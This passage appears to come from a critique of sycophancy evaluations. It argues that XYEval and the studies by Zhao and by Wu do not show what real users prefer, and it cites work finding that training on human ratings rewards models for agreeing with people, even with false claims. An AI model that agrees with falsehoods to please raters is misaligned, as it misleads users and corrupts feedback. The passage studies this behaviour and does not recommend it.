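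Neither XYEval nor the experiments by Zhao and colleagues show what real users prefer. Wu and colleagues decided in advance how their simulated customers would react to a correction, and the folder tasks end before the user can reply. Wu and colleagues do cite research showing that training on human ratings rewards models for agreeing with people. People may like agreement, or the raters may simply not have known that the model was agreeing with something false. To find out which, someone would have to ask the raters again once they knew.
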